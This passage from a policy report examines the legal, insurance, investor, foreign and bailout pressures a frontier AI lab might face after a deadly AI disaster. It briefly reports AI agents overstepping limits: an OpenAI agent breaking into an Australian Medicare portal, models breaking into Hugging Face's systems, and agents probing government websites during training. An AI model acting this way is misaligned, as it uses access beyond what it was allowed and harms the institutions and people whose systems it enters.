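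The middle column probably best describes military AI today. The labs train general-purpose models and then adapt them for government customers, so the government specifies very little about how a model learned to behave. Specifications are also harder to write for a model than for a hatch, because nobody designs each of a model's responses in advance. A contract that permits "all lawful uses", the wording the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic, sets out what the military may do with the model, so it would give the lab little help in a dispute over how the model works.

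Government testing before release would not protect the lab from liability in the utility case either. Under the voluntary process that Trump set up in June 2026, officials examine a model but do not tell the lab how to build it. Even if the Energy Department had urged utilities to adopt AI, it would not have specified the faulty design.

The lab would have other defenses. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what a customer can recover to the fees it paid over the previous 12 months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic and other developers offer similar terms. Such terms would protect the lab against the utility, but not against the families of the dead, who never signed the contract.

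Courts have sometimes limited liability after blackouts to keep it from growing indefinitely. In 1985 New York's highest court ruled against a man who sued the electric company after falling on a dark staircase in his apartment building during the city's 1977 blackout. It did so because his landlord, not he, was the company's customer for the stair lights. A lab could ask for the same protection, since it would be a supplier one step further removed from the victims, though a court might hesitate with hundreds of people dead.

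### Protection that the government can promise in advance

Congress has several times protected companies doing dangerous work that it wanted done. Four existing arrangements might serve as models for AI, and some might already cover an AI lab.

The best-known example is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped what nuclear companies would owe after an accident and guaranteed money for victims up to that cap. Companies had held back after Congress opened nuclear technology to private industry in 1954 because they feared ruinous claims. Government cover for nuclear accidents began with the Manhattan Project, whose contractors negotiated it in the 1940s (Brown, 2021, *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*).

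The Price-Anderson Act covers nuclear accidents differently for power plants and government contractors. A power plant's owner buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that covers, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess up to a cap. For contractors that run nuclear sites for the Department of Energy, the government pays, up to a limit that Congress set at $10 billion in 2005 and tied to inflation. By 2024 that limit had risen to roughly $16 billion, about the same size as the industry's pool for power plants. Congress has extended the Act to 2065.

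This cover includes accidents caused by gross negligence or willful misconduct. Congress twice declined to exclude them, according to Brown, who wrote for a group of the contractors who benefit from the cover. The Energy Department can still fine contractors or seek criminal charges. The cover has cost the government fairly little so far. Payments totaled about $1.5 million by 1988, and Brown counts only two substantial settlements in more than sixty years, one of about $78 million over the Energy Department's Fernald plant in Ohio and one of $375 million in 2016 over the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado. A federal appeals court ruled in 2007 that the government's promise to pay made the contractor defense unavailable in nuclear cases, so a lab that won the same promise for AI might lose the defense.

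Liability coverage for commercial space launches has three layers. A launch company must buy insurance against claims from the public, up to $500 million. Above that, the government may pay a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, more than $3 billion today, if Congress appropriates the money. The company is responsible for anything beyond that. Congress created the government's layer as a temporary measure and has renewed it repeatedly.

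Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president authorize agencies to change contracts in the interest of national defense. Agencies use it to promise to indemnify contractors, or pay the damages they owe, when the work involves "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks. The promise needs no dollar limit or existing appropriation from Congress. It doesn't cover losses caused by the willful misconduct or bad faith of the contractor's senior managers.

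The SAFETY Act of 2002 encourages companies to sell technology that protects against terrorism. A company applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which reviews the product and sets the amount of insurance the company must carry. If terrorists attack and the product fails, victims cannot recover more than that amount from the seller, and courts cannot award punitive damages. If the product has passed a further review, courts also presume that the contractor defense applies, even if the seller's customers were private.

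| Arrangement | Limit on what the company owes | What a frontier lab would need |
|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | About $16 billion per accident, shared by the industry or paid by the government | A new act of Congress, except for a nuclear accident during work for the Energy Department |
| Commercial launch cover | The required insurance, plus anything above the government's layer | A new act of Congress, and a license system on which to base the insurance |
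| Public Law 85-804 | Whatever the contract provides, possibly no limit | A defense contract and a senior official's finding that the work is unusually hazardous |
| SAFETY Act | The insurance that Homeland Security requires | Approval of the model as an anti-terrorism product, then a terrorist attack |

Public Law 85-804 is the easiest option for a lab to use because it needs no new legislation. In the drone example, an indemnity could cover the claims about training that the contractor defense did not block. It would not cover the utility's blackout, because the lab was not working for the government in that case. Without a government order, the Defense Production Act's liability clause would not cover the blackout either.

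The SAFETY Act could cover a commercial sale, such as a lab's sale of its model to utilities as a defense against terrorist hackers. But if the model itself caused the blackout, the law would offer no protection because there would have been no act of terrorism. None of these arrangements would help with the labs' ordinary products, which bring in most of their money, unless Congress acted first.

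### What insurers will pay for

Without a government promise, a lab would rely on insurance and its own money. Insurers are already reluctant to cover AI. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. One of them, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely mentioned AI.

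Insurers have reasons for this beyond caution about a new technology. They usually use nine criteria, set out in 1982 by the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner, to decide whether they can price a risk. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, found in October 2025 that generative AI failed three of them and strained five others. An insurer cannot put a limit on the largest possible loss, because one fault in a popular model could harm thousands of customers at once. It can't estimate a typical loss either, because losses vary so widely. A chatbot's false answer cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. Insurers also cannot see how their customers are using AI.

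The first of these problems is the most serious after a disaster. Insurance depends on most customers not making a claim in the same year, so it fails if a single fault harms them all. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon described the danger as one mistake by an AI provider turning into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

As of October 2025, insurers still offered cover under ordinary liability policies for injuries and physical damage from AI defects, the kind of harm a deadly disaster would cause. However, a standard exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies became available in January 2026, and insurers can adopt it as they renew their policies.

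The labs themselves have some insurance. In October 2025, OpenAI had up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks, according to people familiar with the policy. That would have paid for about three days of the company's spending that year. At an illustrative average of $10 million per death, the policy would run out after 30 deaths. Anthropic paid its copyright settlement, which was five times OpenAI's reported coverage, from its own funds. Both labs have considered setting up captive insurers, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company, but a captive would mostly pay claims with the company's own money.

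The labs' own money would cover more. At $10 million a death, 1,000 deaths would cost $10 billion, or about 8 percent of the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand in 2026. On these figures, lawsuits alone would probably not bankrupt the richest labs unless many thousands of people died, juries added very large punitive damages, or businesses also sued over enormous physical losses. A lab with less cash would run out of money much sooner. The claims would also arrive when sales might be falling and the lab still owed hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power.

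Bankruptcy would not necessarily stop a company's AI development. A US bankruptcy court can let the company keep operating while it deals with its creditors, or let it sell its assets to a buyer that does not take on the old claims. The buyer would get the models, the computers and probably many of the staff, while the original shareholders could lose everything. Liability of this kind threatens the company much more than it threatens AI development.

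### Proposals for a federal backstop

The government could address the gap by paying the part of a very large loss that private insurers will not cover. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare such a backstop for AI in layers, with private insurance paying first. It wants this done in stages, starting with better information, including a federal database of AI incidents and independent organizations to check how companies manage the risks. Without these, insurers cannot set a sensible price for the first layer.

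A single nuclear accident, terrorist attack or AI disaster can cause more losses than the insurance market can absorb. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, before any major nuclear accident, because private companies would not build reactors without it. Britain set up its terrorism insurance pool in 1993 after two bombings in London, and the United States created its own program in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. AI companies already build and sell their models with very little insurance, so Congress does not face the pressure it did in 1957. A backstop created after the first AI disaster would help the industry with later ones, but Congress has also relieved companies of liability for past events, as it did for the airlines after September 11.

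One practical weakness of the nuclear precedent is that Price-Anderson covers roughly a hundred reactors in known locations under a single regulator, whereas companies use frontier models in thousands of places for purposes that the labs may know nothing about. A shared pool like the nuclear industry's might still be easier to fund than it looks. Five labs could match the reactor owners' $16 billion by promising $3.2 billion each, which the largest of them could afford, but they might not agree to pay for a rival's mistakes.

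Some advocates want the nuclear model mainly to make the labs safer. The deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, expecting insurers to demand better safety before selling it. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes a similar case. An auditor chosen by the lab has a reason to be lenient, while an insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated the danger.

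Cristian Trout's 2024 paper *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* comes closest to copying the nuclear system. It would make the developer of a frontier model solely liable for catastrophic harm, even if the developer had been careful, but would cap the developer's total liability and require it to carry insurance. In the utility example, the families would not have to prove that the lab had been careless, but they might not receive full compensation if thousands of people died.

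Nobody knows what such a system would cost. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the federal government require insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical severe AI events, as it has for years required them to do for terrorist attacks. Insurers would, for example, calculate what they would owe if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down many companies at once. This would cost little and wouldn't commit the government to paying for anything. The estimates would be rough, but insurers also had little experience to draw on when they began estimating losses from terrorist attacks.

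### The politics of a liability shield

The Trump administration has publicly refused to protect the labs from lawsuits. In a CNBC interview in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the labs warn of a 10 percent chance of extinction while asking the government to take over their liability. He called that "good business for them, bad business for the American people" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). He also said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

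Bessent's account of the request is one side's version. The main proposal under debate that month was Amodei's call for a slowdown, which included legally binding safety standards and was very different from a request for immunity. But companies often cite compliance with legal standards as a defense in court, so a law that set standards could still partly protect them from liability if lawmakers chose to give compliance that effect.

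There is better evidence that at least one lab has wanted less liability. OpenAI reportedly supported an Illinois bill that would limit what AI developers owe for harm caused by their models. The frontier AI law Illinois enacted, like those in California and New York, focuses on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Such laws could help plaintiffs, because a company's published safety plan and incident reports may become evidence of what it knew.

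Bessent's refusal does not bind Congress, and he could reverse it himself after a disaster. It still matters because he runs the Treasury, which administers the terrorism insurance program that a federal AI backstop might copy. He also said the government would not take responsibility in the labs' place, an objection that would apply equally to a promise to pay their damages and to a law blocking the claims.

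In Congress, the two parties' proposals have mostly pointed toward more liability:

- Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a Senate bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, in both civil and criminal court (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
- Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, drafted a bill that would hold both developers and deployers of AI legally responsible for harm, according to the news site MeriTalk.
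- A House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

Congress could also shield labs indirectly, by preempting state law. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The effect on a lab after a disaster would depend on which state laws the bill overrode. If it displaced only laws written specifically for AI, the utility's victims could still sue for ordinary negligence. If it displaced all state claims about a model's safety, the families might be left with only the claims that the federal duty of care allowed.

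By December the trend had turned against preemption. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious federal bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which they called a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, has drafted a tougher bill that any state could adopt. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would hold frontier developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. It would apply when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. A developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted autonomously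 or unexpectedly.

Under this law, the families in the utility example would have a much easier case, because the blackout would qualify as catastrophic harm and the lab would owe damages even if it had tested the model carefully. The law would not make the utility liable, though the families could still sue it under other laws. If the model had been built on another frontier lab's work, any lab in the chain could owe the full amount and have to recover the others' shares from them. Contract terms that limited liability or forced victims into arbitration would not block the claims.

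The draft has no exemption for government contractors, so it would apply to the drone as well. The contractor defense would probably still protect the lab against the claim about the 90 percent rule, because that defense is federal law and overrides conflicting state law.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy document from November 2026, criticizes that defense. It warns that legal protections written for traditional weapons can shield AI companies from liability when their models fail, even if the companies should have foreseen the risks. Under its proposal, companies working on high-risk military and intelligence AI would have to tell the government about known dangers and serious incidents. Those that knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented their systems could face civil liability for the resulting harm.

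The gap it describes is narrower after Hencely. A lab that concealed a known danger would already lose the contractor defense under Boyle's third condition, and the defense would not cover a lab whose fault lay outside the government's specifications. The framework would add most when the military specified the dangerous feature and the lab recklessly overlooked a hazard it should have noticed. Boyle requires a supplier to disclose only the dangers it knows about, so today a lab that looked less carefully for problems could have a stronger defense.

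## Customers, investors and foreign governments

A lab could win every lawsuit and still close because people stopped buying from it or lending to it, or because other countries shut it out. This could happen without any decision by the U.S. government, and a president who wanted the lab to survive could do little to prevent it.

### What a shutdown costs

When a lab takes products off the market, it loses sales immediately:

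revenue lost = annual revenue × (days ÷ 365) × share of sales affected

If a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue withdrew models that bring in 30 percent of its sales, it would lose about $0.74 billion over 18 days. These inputs are illustrative. The 30 percent is a guess, but the revenue figure is close to Anthropic's when the June 2026 directive took two of its models off sale. Its sales were running at $47 billion a year in late May, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale (Fortune, 2026), and customers who switched to them kept paying Anthropic.

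The table applies the same formula to longer halts. Every row except the first uses Anthropic's annualized revenue for July to September 2026, $68 billion.

| Halt | Days | Share of sales affected | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest models withdrawn, $50 billion a year | 18 | 30% | $0.74 billion |
| Newest models withdrawn | 18 | 30% | $1.0 billion |
| Newest models withdrawn for as long as the shuttle was grounded | 974 | 30% | $54 billion |
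| Every product withdrawn for six months | 183 | 100% | $34 billion |
| Training stopped, every product still on sale | Any | 0% | None at first |

The last row shows why a lab can pause training far more easily than sales. Pausing training hurts the lab later, when rivals release better models.

NASA could manage without commercial customers while the shuttle was grounded because it had a public budget. In August 1986 President Reagan announced that the shuttle would stop launching private satellites, and the program continued without them. A lab that gave up its commercial customers would have almost no income left.

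A rich lab can build up cash reserves that substitute for a public budget. Anthropic was spending about $190 million a day in the third quarter, so the $131 billion it had on hand before its stock market listing would have lasted about 23 months with no sales. The company listed on November 19 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If all of that reached the company, its money would last about 37 months, longer than the shuttle's 32-month grounding.

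That is probably the best case, because existing shareholders sold some of the shares and kept that money, and Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power will raise its daily costs. Still, by this calculation, a long halt would probably not bankrupt the richest lab quickly, and losing its customers might be the greater danger.

### Why customers might not return

The formula assumes every customer comes back when the halt ends. In the $50 billion example, if the customers behind a fifth of the affected sales stayed away for another year, the lab would lose $3 billion more, about four times what it lost during the 18 days.

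Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. InterCapital puts the business share of Anthropic's revenue at about 85 percent. PitchBook (2026), a financial research company, puts it at 80 percent and counts more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year. OpenAI depends more on individual subscribers. PitchBook considers business revenue safer because business customers are under contract, while subscribers stay only out of habit.

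That is reasonable in normal times, but a disaster could reverse it. A company that kept using a model after it had killed people could itself face a negligence suit if something else went wrong, and its lawyers would immediately warn it of this. Its insurer might refuse to cover the risk. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails has much less to fear. Businesses can often change models without replacing the rest of their software, as several of Anthropic's government partners did in March.

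Customers do respond to smaller problems. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to the practical quality of its models compared with its rivals', and also mentions complaints about several Claude versions and about how Fable retained customers' data. Many customers evidently had alternatives, but revenue still rose, and the June withdrawal did not obviously reduce it.

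Washington can also influence customers without issuing an order. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) noted that Anthropic's prospectus treats this as a risk, although companies routinely warn investors about government policy. After the June directive, the cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026), "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk".

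### What shareholders can force

Anthropic's outside shareholders have very little control over it. Its seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single share carrying 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated mission of developing AI responsibly.

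After a disaster, outside shareholders therefore could not vote to close the lab or force its founders to reopen it. They could sell their shares, which would take no cash out of the company but would make it more expensive to raise new money and reduce the value of the shares that employees receive as pay. Researchers with offers from other labs might then leave.

Shareholders who sued Anthropic after a disaster would struggle to argue that the company had hidden the danger. Nolan reported that Anthropic used about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages to describe risks. The company wrote that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

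Investors bought in despite the warnings. The shares opened 34 percent above the offer price on the first day, and for a time the market valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. Buyers may have thought the danger was small or distant. Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested, however many people a disaster kills, so even buyers who took the warnings seriously had a reason to give the possible profits more weight than the public would.

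The June withdrawal gives some idea of how investors treat an interruption, though it was short and nobody had died. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated what Anthropic would be worth 90 days later, both during the controls and after the government lifted them. Its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion, while its pessimistic estimate was about $627 billion during the withdrawal and recovered toward $720 billion afterward. The interruption seems mainly to have made FutureSearch more worried about the worst cases. It was right that Anthropic would probably still list in November.

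### Lenders and OpenAI's delayed listing

OpenAI is more exposed than Anthropic because it spends far more than it earns and needs new money to continue. In June it was reportedly considering delaying its listing until 2027 because Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). By September Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and saying that safety decisions had to come first (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Both motives may be real, so the delay is weak evidence that investors had turned against the company over safety.

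The company's private fundraising shows more clearly that investor support has limits. By December OpenAI had cut its September target of $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Investors willing to discuss a $1.25 trillion valuation still seem to have confidence in the company, but $20 billion would cover the gap between its spending and revenue for only about 11 months at the 2025 rate. If a disaster cut off new investment, OpenAI might have to stop training within a year even if no official ordered it to.

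Lenders could cause trouble for the labs' suppliers. Cloud companies borrow to build data centers because they expect AI companies to rent them. Reuters reported in late November 2026 that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and that the Bank of England had described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank warned that this makes problems in one part of the system more likely to spread, and that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

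Financing becomes circular when a supplier invests in a lab and the lab spends the money on the supplier's products. These ties can be close. According to its filing, Anthropic has a class of nonvoting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". If a disaster cut the lab's sales, the supplier could lose both a customer and money on its shares in the lab, and its lenders might demand higher interest. The supplier might then have to renegotiate the computing contracts that the lab needs for training.

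### The Medicare breach

Foreign governments can keep a lab out of their markets regardless of the White House's position. Australia had a reason to consider doing so in 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

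OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed with how slowly the company had disclosed it (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Three other government systems may also have been affected. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), but that investigators did not believe the agent had reached anyone's personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*).

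For about three months, OpenAI controlled the information much as a state program might have. This did the company little lasting good, because the delay became a large part of Albanese's complaint. The Australian government may not have handled the matter smoothly either. Emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays and worries within the government.

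Albanese called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". By November, according to another Information Age report, Australia was planning a crackdown on AI. This was milder than banning the company's products, but the breach is not known to have exposed personal records, so the response is weak evidence of what a government would do if an American model killed its citizens.

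Foreign governments have restricted AI products over problems less serious than a disaster. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks while it made changes. In February 2025 Australia banned the Chinese lab DeepSeek's products from government devices on security grounds. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to have a general-purpose AI model withdrawn from the European market.

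A ban by one country of Australia's size would cost a lab little, but a joint ban by several large markets could cost it a lot. In the $50 billion example, if governments responsible for a fifth of the lab's sales banned its products for a year, the lab would lose $10 billion in sales. Anthropic already tells investors that governments may close markets to it, though its filing mainly discusses China. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the company warns that Beijing could limit access to American models in response to American restrictions.

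The race argument would matter much less in these decisions. An Australian prime minister has no American lead to defend and would have to answer to Australian families. Many allied governments would still rather see the United States lead in AI than China, and their hospitals and companies may rely on American models. But a foreign government could satisfy both concerns by banning the responsible lab and buying from another American one, or by running a model that anyone can download.

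Washington could still pressure its allies. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. Such a threat might discourage a government from banning a chatbot over a privacy dispute. After a disaster, a foreign leader would find it harder to give way, because voters would see that as putting an American company's sales ahead of their safety.

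### When the owners stop by choice

A lab's own management can also halt its work, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in the fall of 2026. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the company's agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways and that this was its second pause in three months. OpenAI later announced that it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

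The company kept selling its products throughout, so for customers nothing had stopped.

Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30, in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, postponing the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to protect the model's weights from theft and make its behavior more reliable. Smaller-scale research continues. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. The company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

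Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have liked the caution, or decided that six weeks would not matter. The rise is hard to interpret because rumors spread over the same weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could have made its technology look more valuable.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which studies how quickly AI might develop, estimated that a six-week delay at one company would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, 2026). The effect can be this small because the company's researchers can use the time to prepare a better training run, and other labs keep working.

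Competition also limits how long a lab will stop alone. In October Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing that the company would not slow down much unless the rest of the industry did too. The November delay was a small exception. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic's own trial version lasts 14 days. Anthropic seems willing to wait a few weeks alone, but wants its rivals to wait too if the delay is longer.

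After a disaster, employees might refuse to work on the model responsible, and directors might fear lawsuits if they carried on before investigators understood the cause. A parent company with other businesses could close its lab for good, as General Motors did with its robotaxi company Cruise after a pedestrian accident. Google could survive without selling AI models, though many of its other products now use AI. Anthropic has no other business. Its founders would have the votes to order a long halt, but nearly all their wealth would depend on ending it.

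### Too big to fail

The pressures described so far could be enough to make the government side with a lab. More than a billion people use AI, and many businesses have built products on a particular lab's models or reorganized their work around them. If a large lab shut down overnight, software companies would miss deadlines and customer service systems would fail. Some hospitals and government offices would have to return to procedures their staff no longer practice. Officials would hear from employers, and possibly from their own agencies, within hours.

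Rival labs could take over much of this work only if they had enough computers. Replacing a small customer's model may take an afternoon, but moving hundreds of millions of users at once would require a large part of the failed lab's own computing capacity. Until somebody arranged that, the closure would hurt people who had done nothing wrong, and keeping the lab open might look like the simplest way to protect them.

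The financial argument may be even stronger. A disaster at one lab would probably push down the shares of all the others, along with those of chipmakers and cloud companies, because investors would expect stricter rules for the whole industry. Many Americans hold these shares in their retirement accounts. Banks and bondholders have lent against data centers that are valuable only if AI companies keep renting them. In June, a report that OpenAI might delay its listing lowered the shares of banks and of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, according to Dina. A fatal AI disaster would do much more damage, and the government would have to deal with falling markets while responding to the deaths and injuries.

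Banks are the usual example of companies that are too big to fail, but a lab differs from a bank because it holds no deposits. Panicking depositors can empty a healthy bank in days, and its failure can stop other companies from paying their workers. A lab's closure would hurt its investors and suppliers, but the damage would reach banks mainly through loans to data centers, and those buildings would still be standing. The case for a rescue therefore depends on how much borrowing would fail along with the lab, which outsiders can't measure well while the financing remains as opaque as the Bank of England says.

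### What officials have said about a bailout

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that a government "backstop" could help finance the company's computing, then said that OpenAI was not seeking one. Sacks replied on X, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He added that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions, and that if OpenAI failed, other companies would continue the work.

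Bessent's refusal in September 2026 to take over the labs' liability supports the same conclusion. But officials make such promises more easily before a crisis than during one. On September 15, 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt after the government declined to rescue it. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson said that day that he had never considered it appropriate to put taxpayers' money at risk for Lehman. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion because officials feared that its collapse would bring down many other companies.

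Sacks and Paulson were also answering a narrower question than the one a disaster would raise. Sacks had in mind a company that ran out of money because it had spent too much. After a disaster, a rescue would be harder to defend because it would look like a reward for the company that caused the deaths, but the government would also find it harder to refuse if it saw no other way to keep essential services running.

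### Whom a rescue would save

AIG's rescue shows how a government can respond to both pressures. The government took a stake of nearly 80 percent and replaced the chief executive. Policyholders and trading partners got their money, while existing shareholders lost most of their investment. A similar rescue of an AI lab would keep its models running for customers and its computing contracts in force, but its owners would lose control.

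Sacks's argument that other companies would replace a failed lab implies even less government support. If the lab's customers could move to its rivals, the government would only need to keep the computers running until they did. It could help a rival buy the lab's models and take over its data centers. This approach would work best if people blamed a single lab and still wanted AI. If the disaster frightened customers away from every lab, there might be no buyer, and the government would have to choose between supporting the whole industry and letting much of it shrink. It would probably help banks and suppliers first, because their failure would spread furthest.

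The government could also take over the responsible company. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, notes that the Constitution lets the government seize private property, including company shares, if it pays "just compensation". In his simplified example, the government gains control of a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each by paying the shareholders $200 million. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when he wrote, and he argues that the government might be able to take control for far less.

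Courts usually base compensation on market value at the time of the seizure. They generally disregard a fall in price caused by the government's own plans, but a fall caused by a disaster would lower the compensation. A lab that had lost three quarters of its value would therefore cost a quarter as much to seize. Anthropic's structure might make control cheaper still, because the founders' special share and the trust's shares carry most of the power to direct the company and no right to its profits. The government could offer very little for these shares, but the founders would surely argue in court that control of the company was worth a great deal.

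## The lack of a single government sponsor

Before the government could rescue or take over a lab, a federal body would have to be in charge. NASA had that role after the Challenger disaster. In December 2026, no federal agency had it for any frontier lab, although at least eight public bodies could affect what a lab did after a disaster.

### What a sponsor does after an accident

After Challenger, NASA spoke for the shuttle in public, helped investigators find the cause, defended the budget, and decided with its advisers when flights could resume. President Reagan appointed the commission of inquiry and Congress voted the money, but the shuttle was clearly NASA's program.

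| Task | The shuttle after 1986 | A frontier lab in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking for the program | NASA, mainly through Richard Truly | The lab's own executives, and perhaps a White House official on behalf of the whole industry |
| Running the inquiry | A commission appointed by the president | Nobody has the duty, though the president, Congress, several agencies and state prosecutors could each start one |
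| Defending the budget | NASA, before Congress | The lab's finance chief, before investors and lenders |
| Certifying that work may resume | NASA, with outside advisers | Nobody, unless an agency had imposed a ban that it could lift |

A lab's executives would be poor advocates after a disaster that killed many people, and officials have shown little interest in helping them. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held the company's management responsible. NASA's leaders could not disown the shuttle, because they ran it.

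The largest gap is in investigation. AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates private airliner crashes whether or not the airline wants it to. The Department of Homeland Security had a Cyber Safety Review Board that examined serious hacking incidents, but it dismissed the members in January 2025. OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the July break-in themselves. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, has called for mandatory incident reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents. In a statement the institute published about a panel discussion on the recent break-ins, Arnold said that voluntary reports from companies "have proven insufficient".

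Without a designated investigator, a lab might face several inquiries at once, each requiring the same records and concluding at a different time. The advisory groups slowed NASA's return to flight, but one agency coordinated the work.

Official safety certification is also missing. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restored Anthropic's models by withdrawing its own letter, which ended a restriction but did not certify that the models were safe. The NSA's classified tests could not provide that certification because they measure only hacking ability. A lab that nobody had ordered to stop could resume at any time, but its customers and insurers would have no official finding to rely on.

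### Eight bodies with a hand in AI

The public bodies that deal with AI have different goals for it, and most have more power to stop a lab than to support one.

| Body | Main interest in AI | What it could do after a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| White House and its task force | Staying ahead of China without alarming the public | Direct the agencies and lift their restrictions, but spend only what Congress allows |
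| Pentagon | Models it can use without a supplier's restrictions | Keep buying, exclude the lab, or place priority orders |
| National Security Agency (part of the Pentagon) | Early access to powerful models, and secrecy for dangerous findings | Test models and press labs to hold back research |
| Commerce Department | Technology exports, and keeping sensitive technology from rivals | Cut off a model by letter, or test it at the department's own center |
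| Energy Department | Scientific research and nuclear security | Offer supercomputers and research partnerships |
| Treasury | Stable markets and secure banks | Design a rescue, or refuse one |
| Congress | Depends on the party and the committee | Hold hearings, demand documents, vote money and pass laws |
| States | Protecting their residents | Investigate, sue and enforce their own AI laws |

States have no say in national security, but California and Delaware already have some experience of bargaining with a lab. In 2025 their attorneys general obtained concessions from OpenAI before it could restructure its business.

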